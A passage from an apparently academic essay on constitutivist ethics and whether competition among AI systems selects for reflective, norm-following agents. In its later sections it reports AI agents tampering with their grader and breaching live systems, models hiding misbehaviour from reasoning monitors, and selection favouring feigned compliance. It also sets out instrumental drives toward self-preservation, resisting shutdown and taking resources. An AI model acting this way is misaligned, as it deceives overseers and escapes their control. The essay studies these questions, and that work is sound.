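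Korsgaard could reply that any creature that weighs considerations must follow some principle in doing so, and is therefore already an agent in her sense. But the copper trader needed only a policy for its own choices, not a law for everyone, and a Martian could presumably manage with such a policy too. If constitutivists call the Martians agents, the moral law isn't constitutive of agency. If they deny that the Martians have reasons, they have to say that a creature working out how to relieve its own pain has no reason to relieve it.

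They could also say that Martians have a different kind of reason, with a different source. Leffler finds this disingenuous, because we can imagine the Martians to be as similar to us as we like. The position is consistent, though, and pluralists about agency should be happy with it. It means that norms derived from one kind of agency do not bind other kinds of competent reasoner.

Leffler's other new version is aimed at theories like Smith's. Smith doesn't need actual agents to have any inescapable aim, because on his view their reasons depend on what their ideal counterparts would want. Even a Martian might have an ideal counterpart. Leffler asks why agents should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one, who is merely very good. A very good adviser may be good enough, just as a knife can cut bread without being perfectly sharp.

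One of Leffler's examples is an adviser who prefers lasagna to mac and cheese, mac and cheese to spaghetti carbonara, and carbonara to lasagna. These preferences are circular, so the adviser isn't fully coherent. But the adviser prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all three, so the incoherence never affects the advice about dinner.

Smith holds that the desires of ideal agents have special authority because we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating well. Leffler answers that we can find this out by deliberating well *enough*. In the pasta case, the ideal adviser and the good-enough adviser both recommend the Bolognese, but they won't always agree. An adviser with perfectly robust capacities might want to help everyone, while one who is merely shrewd and careful might want the trader to sell the copper to the highest bidder. Smith can say that the first is the better agent, but the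 trader can accept this and still ask why it should take the better agent's advice. Leffler suspects that Paakkunainen's proposal has the same problem.

### A norm for whoever asks

The appeal to inescapability shows only that if a being asks what it has reason to do, it is subject to whatever norms come with asking. This conditional claim is useful against a skeptic, who by definition has asked. But it would be true even if nobody asked anything, and Ferrero says outright that beings indifferent to reasons can exist.

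Psychological inescapability would at least support a prediction about behavior, because people will keep acting on an aim they cannot give up. But it fails as a reply to Enoch because it does not give the aim authority. Dialectical inescapability is a better reply, but it does not help predict how many agents will ask for reasons.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 trading systems deliberate about their reasons today, and that only 10 do after many rounds of competition. The norms would still apply to each of those 10. But whether shmagents would win such a competition, and whether agents would edit themselves into shmagents, depends on facts that we can't learn by analysing what it is to ask a question. Similarly, nobody can work out how many people will speak French in 2200 from the grammar that applies to all French speakers.

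## Being bound by a norm and complying with it

A norm can bind an agent that doesn't comply with it. Tax law, for example, applies to residents whether they pay or not. Likewise, even if a norm with real authority applied to every trading system that deliberates about its reasons, a system could still ignore it. It is harder to explain how an agent could break a norm that is part of what makes it an agent, and the explanation affects how much good behavior we can expect from agents that survive selection.

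### Defective gold

Peter Railton raised the difficulty with the example of a chemist who finds that the metal in her sample tray has atomic number 82. She has discovered that the metal isn't gold, not that it is "defective gold". Likewise, if satisfying a norm is what makes conduct an action, nobody can act badly. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, uses the name Violability for the requirement that a good theory allow a norm to apply to something and require p of it even though the thing doesn't do p.

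Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, examined the related idea that a norm applies to an agent only if the agent could violate it. A strong version seems too demanding, because it would mean that norms don't apply to a perfectly rational agent that couldn't go wrong. But the bad-action problem doesn't depend on it, because people do act badly and a theory of action has to allow for that.

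If the copper trader doesn't act when it breaks its promise, then agents do comply with the norm whenever they act, but the rival still doesn't get its copper and goes bankrupt. If breaking the promise is an action, then the trader is an agent that violates the norm, so being an agent doesn't guarantee good behavior.

According to *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025), most constitutivists hold that an action has to aim at its standard of success but doesn't have to meet it, though Korsgaard may be an exception.

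### Korsgaard's answer: acting badly is acting less

Korsgaard, who devotes a chapter of *Self-constitution* to defective action, saw that her account seemed to explain the authority of norms "rather too well", because it seemed to imply that bad actions are not actions at all. Her answer relies on her view that self-constitution comes in degrees. A bad action is still an action even though it does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house even though it provides poor shelter.

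She also describes what a badly unified agent is like, using the cities and souls in Plato's *Republic*. Each of the defective ones has a law, but the wrong law. Plato ranks them from best to worst:

1. Aristocracy, the only just constitution, in which reason rules for the good of the whole.
2. Timocracy, ruled by honor.
3. Oligarchy, ruled by prudence.
4. Democracy, ruled by whichever desire comes along next.
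5. Tyranny, ruled by a single obsession.

The copper trader is an oligarch in Plato's sense. Plato says that such people deal honestly where their reputation is at stake, and that their dishonesty shows in how they treat orphans in their care, whom they can cheat with impunity. A small rival that can't afford to sue is in much the same position as the orphans.

This is a reasonable ranking of characters, but a less convincing ranking of how unified they are. The tyrant comes last, although everything he does serves one purpose. Korsgaard can reply that his actions come from his obsession and not from him as a whole. That may be true of a human tyrant, who has other needs that the obsession suppresses, but not of a trader built with a single aim.

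Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, similarly objects that wrongdoers often reflect carefully on their plans and may be well unified. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard can't account for evil.

Pauer-Studer's further objection seems to me more damaging. In deriving morality, Korsgaard identifies the law of a free will with the categorical imperative, but when she explains bad action, she says that a person can choose a different law. If the derivation works, an autonomous person has no other law to choose.

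Korsgaard could say that the tyrant's principle has the form of a law but the wrong content. But then the tyrant satisfies the norm that makes him an agent and violates only the moral law, which Korsgaard has to establish separately.

### How bad an agent can get

If actions can be more or less defective, there may be a point below which they stop being actions. Lindeman attributes to Korsgaard and several other constitutivists what she calls the Threshold Commitment, which is that a thing must satisfy the norms of its kind to at least some degree in order to belong to it. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that an encyclopedia that gets too far out of date is no longer an encyclopedia. (Ferrero once told Lindeman that some coffee was so bad that it wasn't even coffee, and years later he still refuses to take this back. She maintains that it was coffee.)

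Lindeman objects that some kinds have no such minimum, since even a terrible spouse is still a spouse. Coleman (2023), in *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds*, thinks the objection fails, and stresses that we collectively set the existence conditions of social kinds. Nobody set the existence conditions of agency, so either way, we may not learn much about agents from examples like marriage.

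The argument about selection hardly depends on who is right. Suppose that compliance runs from 0 to 100 and that anything below 30 isn't an agent. Competition could push every agent from 90 down to 31, and all of them would still be agents bound by the norm. Constitutivists would have to show that an agent at 31 complies enough to, for example, keep its promises to small firms.

Without a threshold, the guarantee is even weaker. Ferrero points out in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that there might then be maximally defective agents, which violate the norm as much as possible but are still agents. Constitutivists couldn't tell such an agent that it must comply or stop being an agent.

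### Breaking a rule and leaving the practice

Pauer-Studer solves the problem by giving up the claim that agency as such commits anyone to morality. She distinguishes constitutive rules, which make up a practice, from regulative rules, which guide the people taking part in it. One rule can be both, as in chess. If a player moves a pawn crosswise by mistake, her opponent will correct her and the game will go on, but if she keeps doing it, he will conclude that she is no longer playing chess.

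Pauer-Studer thinks of morality as a practice in which people make claims on one another and assess whether those claims are valid. Its constitutive principle is the law of Kant's Kingdom of Ends. The tests for particular maxims, such as whether everyone could act on them, are regulative rules. Someone who sees that her maxim fails these tests and acts on it anyway is still a moral agent. Someone who rejects the tests altogether may stop being a moral agent but is still an agent.

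A trader that cancels this one shipment but accepts that the rival has a legitimate complaint is still taking part in morality. A trader that keeps promises only to firms that can retaliate is not taking part, though it can go on trading.

This fits ordinary wrongdoing much better than degrees of self-constitution do. It also avoids a problem in Korsgaard's reply to Cohen about the Mafioso. She conceded that whether the Mafioso gives up his code depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on", and Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of moral principles can't depend on how much a gangster reflects.

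But if agency doesn't supply the authority of morality, something else must. Pauer-Studer argues that we all have reason to endorse the practice because other people's actions affect us, and without common rules we would be at the mercy of their arbitrary wills. She says this reason isn't merely instrumental. Still, it is a reason for agents who are socially vulnerable, and it would presumably have less force for an AI system that others could do little to help or harm. She accepts that an agent may fail to commit itself to morality, and thinks any theory that leaves room for serious wrongdoing has to allow for this.

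### What selection can act on

Whichever answer is right, bad agents exist and act, and some of them do well. Any successful answer must allow for this, because it has to explain how an agent can violate a norm that binds it. So even if moral norms bind every agent that survives selection, it doesn't follow that any of those agents complies.

The Price equation makes this more precise, because its selection term depends on the covariance between a trait and the number of successors. If a norm binds all agents, being bound doesn't vary among them, so its covariance with the number of successors is zero and selection among agents can't act on it. Selection can act on compliance, which does vary, and the direction depends on whether complying increases or decreases an agent's number of successors.

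For example, suppose that 50 traders always keep their promises and another 50 break any promise that nobody can enforce. If the promise-breakers leave 10% more successors per round, they will outnumber the promise-keepers by about 117 to 1 after fifty rounds, though the norm binds all of them throughout. If customers find out and take their business elsewhere, giving the promise-keepers the 10% advantage instead, the ratio is reversed. Selection can favor deception in bargaining for a similar reason.

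A constitutivist might object that a constitutive aim is more than a standard, because every agent actually pursues it, as Velleman's agents want to make sense of themselves. The aim should therefore have some effect on conduct. I think this is right, but aims vary in strength. If acting on the aim puts an agent at a disadvantage, selection will tend to favor systems in which it is weak, perhaps as weak as agency allows.

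An agent may also recognize that an act is wrong and do it anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack that it called harmful when asked about it separately.

### When moral AI undermines itself

Complying with a norm can come to yield a lower payoff than not complying, even when many people want compliance. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which randomly paired members play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma through AI systems. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each, with T > R > P > S.

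Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus b from mutual cooperation, and it is large enough (R + b > T) that they would rather cooperate than defect when they expect the other person to cooperate. Nobody can see another person's type. Before playing, each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both players see which AI the other has chosen.

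Ao and Wu illustrate the model with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3. Suppose that 40% of the population are conditional cooperators. With these numbers and no AI, they would trust a stranger only if they were at least half the population, so everyone defects and gets 1.

Once moral AI is available, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the rest cooperate when they meet someone who has. Conditional cooperators now get about 1.3 on average, leaving out the bonus. Selfish people never adopt moral AI, but they exploit those who do and get about 2.1. So everyone does better on average than before, but selfish people gain the most.

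Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time. Their main result is that selfish people gain ground whenever both types are present and the share of conditional cooperators, x, satisfies

$$x > \frac{P-S}{R+b-S}$$

With the numbers above, the cutoff is 1/6. The share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% toward 1/6, and the use of moral AI falls to zero. If the share of conditional cooperators starts below the cutoff, nobody adopts moral AI, everyone defects, and selection stops because both types get the same payoff. Hendrycks expected moral constraints to be a competitive handicap. Here the constraint helps the people who adopt it, but selfish people benefit even more from the cooperation it makes possible.

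Human preferences evolve in this model. The moral AI needs none, so the model doesn't describe reflective AI agents drifting away from norms that bind them. It also doesn't count against the authority of such norms. But a constitutive norm requiring cooperation would bind both selfish people and conditional cooperators, and adding it to the model would change the outcome only if it changed somebody's conduct or payoffs. Even perfect compliance doesn't ensure that an AI system lasts, since the moral AI can't defect and still disappears because people stop choosing it.

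The result doesn't predict what will happen in real markets, where firms deal with each other repeatedly and can build reputations. It also depends on people having to play with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu show that if people can refuse and get a payoff between S and R, there is an equilibrium in which both types use moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then cooperates, and selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. But selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, and better in some.

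Refusing a deal also has to be better than being cheated. If it is worse, the original result returns. A small firm with only one possible supplier could easily be worse off with no deal than if it were cheated.

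## Whether selection favors reflective agents or effective non-agents

The trading systems in the earlier examples could mostly weigh their options and consider what they had reason to do, but competition might not keep producing traders like that. A norm that binds every reflective agent doesn't restrain an effective non-agent, meaning a system that competes successfully without reflective agency. So the hope that norms of agency will govern the distant descendants of today's systems depends on the evolutionary claim that reflection helps systems compete, or at least doesn't hinder them much.

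### How selection produces goal-directed systems

The argument that selection builds agents starts from unpredictable conditions. If food always lay in the same place, an organism could inherit a fixed route to it, but if the food moves, the organism does better with feedback control, comparing where it is with where it needs to be and correcting the difference. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses two marks of goal-directed systems that the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified. Such a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and it compensates for disturbances along the way. For example, the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90% in this way.

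A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton (2025) use this example in *Agency in Humans and AI* and describe a virtuous circle in which acting provides feedback that makes an organism better at staying alive. They also point out that wired-in responses take less cognitive work and serve an organism well in recurring circumstances, but adapt poorly to new ones. If so, selection should favor agency only where conditions vary enough to justify the extra cognitive work.

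The psychologist Michael Tomasello built a history of agency on a similar idea in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), using living animals as stand-ins for ancestors. Lizards represent early vertebrates, which pursued goals flexibly and could hold back from acting. Squirrels represent early mammals, which could also imagine several ways of reaching a goal and choose among them before moving. Great apes represent ancestral apes, which also understood causes and had a further level of control for monitoring their own decisions. Early humans then began to forage with partners, forming joint goals and holding each other to their roles, and their descendants extended this to whole cultural groups with shared norms. Much of the uncertainty that drove these steps came from other members of the same species.

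This sequence is encouraging for constitutivists because it ends with creatures that ask one another for reasons, but it traces only one lineage in hindsight, and bacteria and sponges have done very well without following it. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that we would see a history of progress even if progress were very unlikely. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, all observers would still be on the remaining 0.1%. The last step in Tomasello's sequence also depended on humans needing partners whose goals differed from their own. Copies of one AI model that share a goal may have much less need to hold each other to account.

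In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that an evolved thing can be treated as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. For example, biologists can treat a cactus as if it were an agent that grows spines to survive. But in some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile. This helps those genes spread, so it makes no sense as a goal of the plant. In a review of the book, Wilson objects that both plants and people have unity of purpose to varying degrees, so the condition can't draw as sharp a line as Okasha wants.

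Unity of purpose falls far short of the unity that Korsgaard requires, since a cactus can have it without ever having to settle a conflict between impulses. But the idea suggests that selection will build whole agents instead of collections of parts when the parts succeed or fail together. Most of a cactus's genes depend on the same cactus to reach the next generation. The components of an AI system are less closely tied, because developers can reuse a good component and scrap the rest.

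James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject biological agency as an explanatory concept in *Biological Agency: A Concept Without a Research Program* (2025). Some biologists and philosophers think that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that evolved feedback mechanisms explain the same behavior, and they find no evidence that talk of agency helps anyone do experiments. If they are right, then saying that selection builds agents means, for most organisms, only that it builds feedback mechanisms. People do deliberate, but the feedback mechanisms of larvae would then be no evidence that evolution tends toward deliberation.

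### What reflection adds and what it costs

Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. They steer by light, but Okasha thinks the benefit probably comes from something correlated with light levels, such as avoiding predators. If a new predator began to hunt at that brightness, the plankton would keep steering by light until selection changed them, which could take many generations.

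A reflective agent in the same position could notice that its goal no longer served any purpose it cared about, and drop the goal within its own lifetime. Reflection lets a system change its ends as well as its means, which planning alone cannot do. Reflection can also help an agent settle conflicts between goals that nobody ranked in advance, and explain to partners what it will do in an unfamiliar case.

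But an agent that can question its goals can also drop goals that selection favored. Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible should be donating sperm or eggs, and hardly anyone donates for that reason. Many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. His explanation is that human dispositions evolved under different conditions. Reflection probably widens the gap between how people behave and what would maximize their offspring, because it allows them to decide that other things matter more.

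Reflection also has more ordinary disadvantages. Deliberation takes time and computing power. A trading system that stops to consider whether an order is worth filling may fill it late, and many customers would prefer one that never does. Developers can also do the reflecting themselves. When a trading system's goal becomes outdated, its owner can replace the goal overnight, and the system then adapts as well as a reflective one would, even though it cannot question anything. Organisms evolved without owners to replace their goals, so a history of biological agency may overstate what artificial systems have to gain from reflection.

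### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom describes a scenario in which this division of labor reaches its limit. People upload their minds to computers and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to separate minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds, which works best when the modules follow a common standard. An upload that used to do its own accounts now buys time on an arithmetic module. It also hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

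Bostrom's main worry is that this scenario could produce a rich and sophisticated society with no conscious beings, and so nobody whose welfare mattered. Reflective agency is different from consciousness, but the scenario threatens it just as directly, because the uploads also hand over the task of deciding what to do. An executive module could be extremely good at ranking options against a list of goals without ever evaluating the goals themselves. Enoch introduced the shmagent to ask why anyone should be an agent, but in this scenario it would be an economic competitor that acts without considering reasons.

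Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome. He allows that modules might have to be tailored to one another so closely that minds of roughly human scope remain the most efficient arrangement, but he sees no strong reason to count on that. Current AI agents provide evidence for both possibilities. According to Chai and Railton, recent agents often combine several components, and a prominent line of research has specialized agents delegating tasks to one another. But most agents are still built around a general-purpose model, which is some evidence that keeping many abilities together is advantageous.

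He also distinguishes two senses in which one type can outcompete another. The losers might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

### How a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose that reflective agents start out as 99% of a population of trading systems, so that their odds are 99 to 1, and that reflection gives them 2% lower fitness than their rivals. Their odds then fall by a factor of 0.98 per generation:

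$$\text{odds}_t = 99 \times 0.98^{\,t}$$

The two types are equally common when the odds reach 1, at $t = \ln 99 / (-\ln 0.98)$, or about 228 generations. After roughly another 228, reflective agents are down to 1% of the population. With a 10% disadvantage, the two types are equally common after about 44 generations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and puts its length at three months to a year. At that pace, 228 generations would take between 57 and 228 years.

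These odds are compatible with either of Bostrom's two senses. If reflective agents increase by 1% per generation while their rivals increase by about 3%, there will be almost ten times as many reflective agents at parity as at the start. If reflective agents instead decrease by 1% while their rivals increase by 1%, the odds change in the same way, but only a tenth of the original number of reflective agents will be left at parity.

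In the growing case, selection would keep producing reflective agents, but that would do little to help a small firm once most of the traders it had to deal with were non-agents. Bostrom regards even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have served better purposes. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever.

A small advantage has an equally large effect. Reflective agents that start at 1% of the population with a 2% advantage reach parity after about 232 generations. The advantage doesn't have to be constant. Suppose reflective agents leave 2% fewer successors than their rivals in nineteen generations out of twenty, but every twentieth generation faces a change that nobody planned for, such as a new law that makes the usual trading strategies illegal. Reflective agents keep their share of the population if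 they leave about 47% more successors than their rivals in that one generation, and slowly increase it if they leave 50% more.

Reflective agents can persist even if selection works against them. If developers put reflection back into 1% of the unreflective lineages every generation, perhaps because some customers insist on it, reflective agents with a 2% disadvantage will remain at half the population indefinitely. If developers do this to only 0.1% of those lineages, the share settles at about 5%. This reintroduction belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and for AI it could easily matter more than selection. Nobody seems to have measured how reflection affects the fitness of AI systems, so it is uncertain even whether it helps or hurts.

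### Two models of selection among AI systems

Harris has modeled how traits spread among AI systems, and so have Lo and Zhao. Neither model includes reflection, but both help show when it could matter.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and its fitness is determined by how much computing power humans give those successors. Fitness can fall toward zero in this model because nothing prevents programs from designing worse successors.

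A program's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness over many generations, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. Selection could therefore favor reflection even if reflecting lowered a program's immediate fitness, provided that it led to better designs. For example, a lineage whose average fitness starts at 0.9 and settles at 1.2 will eventually outnumber one that stays at 1.1.

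To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. Average fitness then converges to the highest level that any program can reach or approach, and the locked copies take over the population. They might still reason well about their work, but almost no program would be designing anything new, so skill at redesign would no longer give reflective programs an advantage.

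Harris also considers a case in which fitness is the sum of independent contributions from real capability and from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same assumptions, selection drives both to their maximum. Similarly, if evaluators reward convincing reasons, selection should favor systems that are good at giving them, whether or not the reasons play any part in what those systems do. Harris suggests that objective tests would remove the pressure to deceive human judges, though programs might still find ways to game the tests.

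The model leaves out communication, coalitions and any adjustment to what other programs do. In Tomasello's account, the more demanding forms of agency give an advantage precisely in dealing with others, so the model can't show whether they would give one among AI systems.

Lo and Zhao ask when selection favors AI behavior that benefits humans. In their model, an AI system either provides a service to humans, at a cost of a fraction $c$ of its resources, or spends everything on its own replication. In each generation there is a probability $p$ of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hits every member of a lineage at once. Humans then help to restore helpful systems with probability $s$ and unhelpful ones with probability $1-s$. If humans give no other rewards, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is

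$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

where $s$ is above one half and results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares a lineage's ability to restore itself with the restoration that humans can provide. Helpfulness works as insurance, and $p/c$ is its value when humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't recover alone. The middle term subtracts for restoration that goes to unhelpful systems by mistake, and the last term for self-reliance.

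If a shock has a 2% chance of occurring and helping carries a 10% loss, selection favors lineages that help 20% of the time, provided humans always choose correctly whom to restore and the lineage cannot restore itself. If humans choose correctly 95% of the time, this falls to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, it falls to about 4%. Once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can, selection favors no helpfulness, however carefully humans choose.

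None of these systems needs to ask for reasons. A non-agent can be helpful because helpfulness gets it restored, and a reflective agent can be outcompeted because it helps too much. So a constitutivist can't use evidence about whether reflection survives to settle whether decent treatment does, or vice versa.

The level of helpfulness that selection favors may also be too low for humans to survive. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories with identical starting conditions, AI became helpful enough in time to keep the human population growing in only 52%. The outcomes differed because of the timing of shocks. But if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive the human population to zero under the model's assumptions, because a shrinking human population would leave them helpless after a shock. Lo and Zhao generally assume that AI populations adapt at once to the best available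 policy, and they stipulate how AI affects human population growth. They offer the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that fears of ruthless AI competitors confuse two kinds of selection. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, so natural selection gave them drives to survive, reproduce and get ahead of rivals. An AI system that loses power stops and does nothing to restore it. Users select AI systems for usefulness, which he thinks makes them the opposite of selfish. He worries instead about sycophancy, because a system that pleases its users may also encourage their delusions.

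If he is right, humans have less to fear from effective non-agents, but constitutivists also have less reason to expect reflective agents. Users mostly want help with ends they have already chosen. They also want systems that can cope with surprises, which favors the ability to plan and to understand what the user wants. It doesn't obviously favor the ability to judge whether the user's ends are worth pursuing, although developers who want their systems to refuse harmful requests have to instill something like that ability.

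Heylighen is probably right that nothing in today's market selects directly for a desire to dominate. But developers can select only for what they measure, and an agent can score well without being useful. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents also helped break into Hugging Face's live systems. The agents may have done all this without having drives of their own in Heylighen's sense. (Whether almost any goal leads to such behavior is the question about instrumental drives.) Moreover, usefulness to humans will remain the test only as long as humans do the selecting.

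### Whether present AI systems are reflective agents

Today's AI agents are clearly agents in the thin sense, but skeptics deny that they are anything more. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of autonomy, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. They think only organisms are arguably agential so far, and they call much of today's agentic AI a sophisticated facade over mathematical operations on large arrays of numbers. Heylighen similarly holds that AI systems have acquired preferences but no values of their own, and can set goals only in service of a goal someone else gave them.

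These arguments set the wrong test for constitutivism. A patient who depends entirely on machines to stay alive can still decide what she has reason to do, so self-maintenance doesn't seem necessary for reflection. People can also reflect on their values even though, as Street stresses, they get most of them from evolution and from one another. And describing a system as arrays of numbers doesn't rule out that it deliberates, any more than describing a brain as neurons does.

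Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Current AI agents do fairly well on several of these, since they form plans, choose subgoals, use tools and adjust to results. Chai and Railton separately list more sophisticated capacities, including self-reflection and self-regulation by norms. They say that humans still set most of the final goals and that chatbots lack a unified self, but they think neural networks could learn models of themselves and use these models to assess which of their own processes lead to harm.

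One argument that present systems already reflect appeals to their behavior. A chatbot may consider a request, decline it because it would hurt someone, and revise its own draft after finding a fault in it. This looks like stepping back from a goal and deciding whether it provides a reason. Whether it is depends mainly on whether the considerations the chatbot states influence what it does. Heylighen cites evidence that language models make up plausible explanations for their responses instead of reconstructing how they arrived at them, though he adds that humans regularly do this too.

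Training can also make stated reasons diverge from conduct. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized AI models for misbehavior revealed in their written reasoning. When this pressure was strong, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

Lo and Zhao's model suggests why harsher penalties may not help. In one example, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems and cut the replication of any they judge unhelpful. Selection favors real compliance only when the cut is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller cut favors systems that ignore humans. With a larger cut, systems that only appear to comply do best, because evaluators sometimes penalize honest systems by mistake.

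The experiment by Baker and colleagues undermines the use of written reasoning as evidence of reflection, at least once training has rewarded how the reasoning reads. It doesn't show that the models had no reasons for what they did, since an employee who stops mentioning his shortcuts still has reasons for taking them. The evidence supports at most the claim that some present systems can do part of what reflective agents do, with an uncertain and uneven effect on their conduct. Competition won't necessarily make their reasoning guide their conduct, because a customer who chose between two trading systems by comparing their explanations could easily pick the one whose explanations had nothing to do with its trades.

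## Instrumental drives compared with constitutive aims

Heylighen expects AI systems to lack a drive to survive because natural selection never gave them one. But a system with a goal may still protect itself, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. Self-protection would then be an instrumental drive, a subgoal useful for a wide range of final goals, which are goals a system pursues for their own sake. Instrumental drives are easy to confuse with constitutive aims because both would belong to almost any kind of agent, including ones nobody has built yet.

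### Why almost any goal leads to the same subgoals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he argues, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It can't play chess if it is turned off, and more computers would let it play more. Its goal doesn't involve people, so it has no particular reason to care whether they get hurt.

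Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists five subgoals of this kind:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can do more for its goal.
- Goal preservation: its future self will work for the present goal only if it still has that goal.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to improve decisions, whatever they are about.
- Better technology: an agent with more efficient methods gets more of what it wants from the same inputs.
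- Resources: matter, energy and time are useful for almost any project.

Omohundro also argues that competition in markets and in nature pushes agents toward consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can make money from her confusion. But competitors create this pressure only by exploiting the inconsistencies they find. An AI system that could inspect its own design might remove other inconsistencies before competitors exploit them.

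All of these subgoals have exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses this example to illustrate that intelligence isn't worth having when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the instrumental value of an action depends on its drawbacks, the constraints, and the available alternatives. Even goal preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

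Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), defines drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have instrumental reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

### Three cases in four

A hypothetical trading system can let its owner shut it down for good, or stay on and then choose to trade only copper, only tin or only zinc for the rest of its existence. The first option leads to one final state and the second to any of three. Nobody knows how the system ranks these four states, so we treat all 24 possible rankings as equally likely. Each state comes top in six rankings, so staying on is best in 18 of the 24, or three quarters.

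In the remaining case, the system would rather be off than trade anything to stay on. It is still an agent, and choosing to shut down is not a mistake. A constitutive aim would have to be present in all four cases. If Velleman is right, for example, even the system that shuts itself down is trying to make sense of itself, and it succeeds if it knows that it wants to be off.

| | Instrumental drive | Constitutive aim |
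|---|---|---|
| Source | Its usefulness for the agent's final goals | What it is to act |
| Strength | A tendency: present for most goals in most situations | A necessity: present in every action |
| Can other considerations outweigh it? | Yes, and it disappears when it stops being useful | Yes, but it remains present |
| Moral content | None of its own | Depends on the account, from none to respect for everyone |

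Instrumental drives and constitutive aims can produce similar behavior. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to model themselves carefully, because a careless change to themselves could ruin their pursuit of their goals. Velleman's agents also try to understand themselves, whatever their goals are. A system with only the instrumental drive would stop seeking self-knowledge if it were no longer useful, but would still make choices. On Velleman's account, something that lost the aim of understanding itself altogether would no longer be an agent.

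Instrumental drives are also connected to constitutive aims, because the drives appear when the instrumental principle leads agents with many different ends to the same means. So even a version of constitutivism that derives only this principle implies that most agents have some reason to do what Omohundro fears.

An agent stops acting on a drive as soon as something else serves its goals better. In the example, suppose that the value the system puts on each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. Suppose also that the system has to fight its owner to stay on, which takes 0.25 off the value of doing so. The chance that staying on is best then falls from 75% to about 50%. Other considerations can also outweigh the reasons that come from a constitutive aim, as Katsafanas concedes, but the agent still has the aim when that happens.

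Drives with no moral content can still produce good behavior. The copper trader needs customers, so it may keep most of its promises. Bostrom allows that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, to get deals it would otherwise miss. But he warns against relying on instrumental reasons for safety. If a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi cooperates with humans only because this gets it more digits, it will destroy them once it expects to get more that way.

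### What the theorems establish

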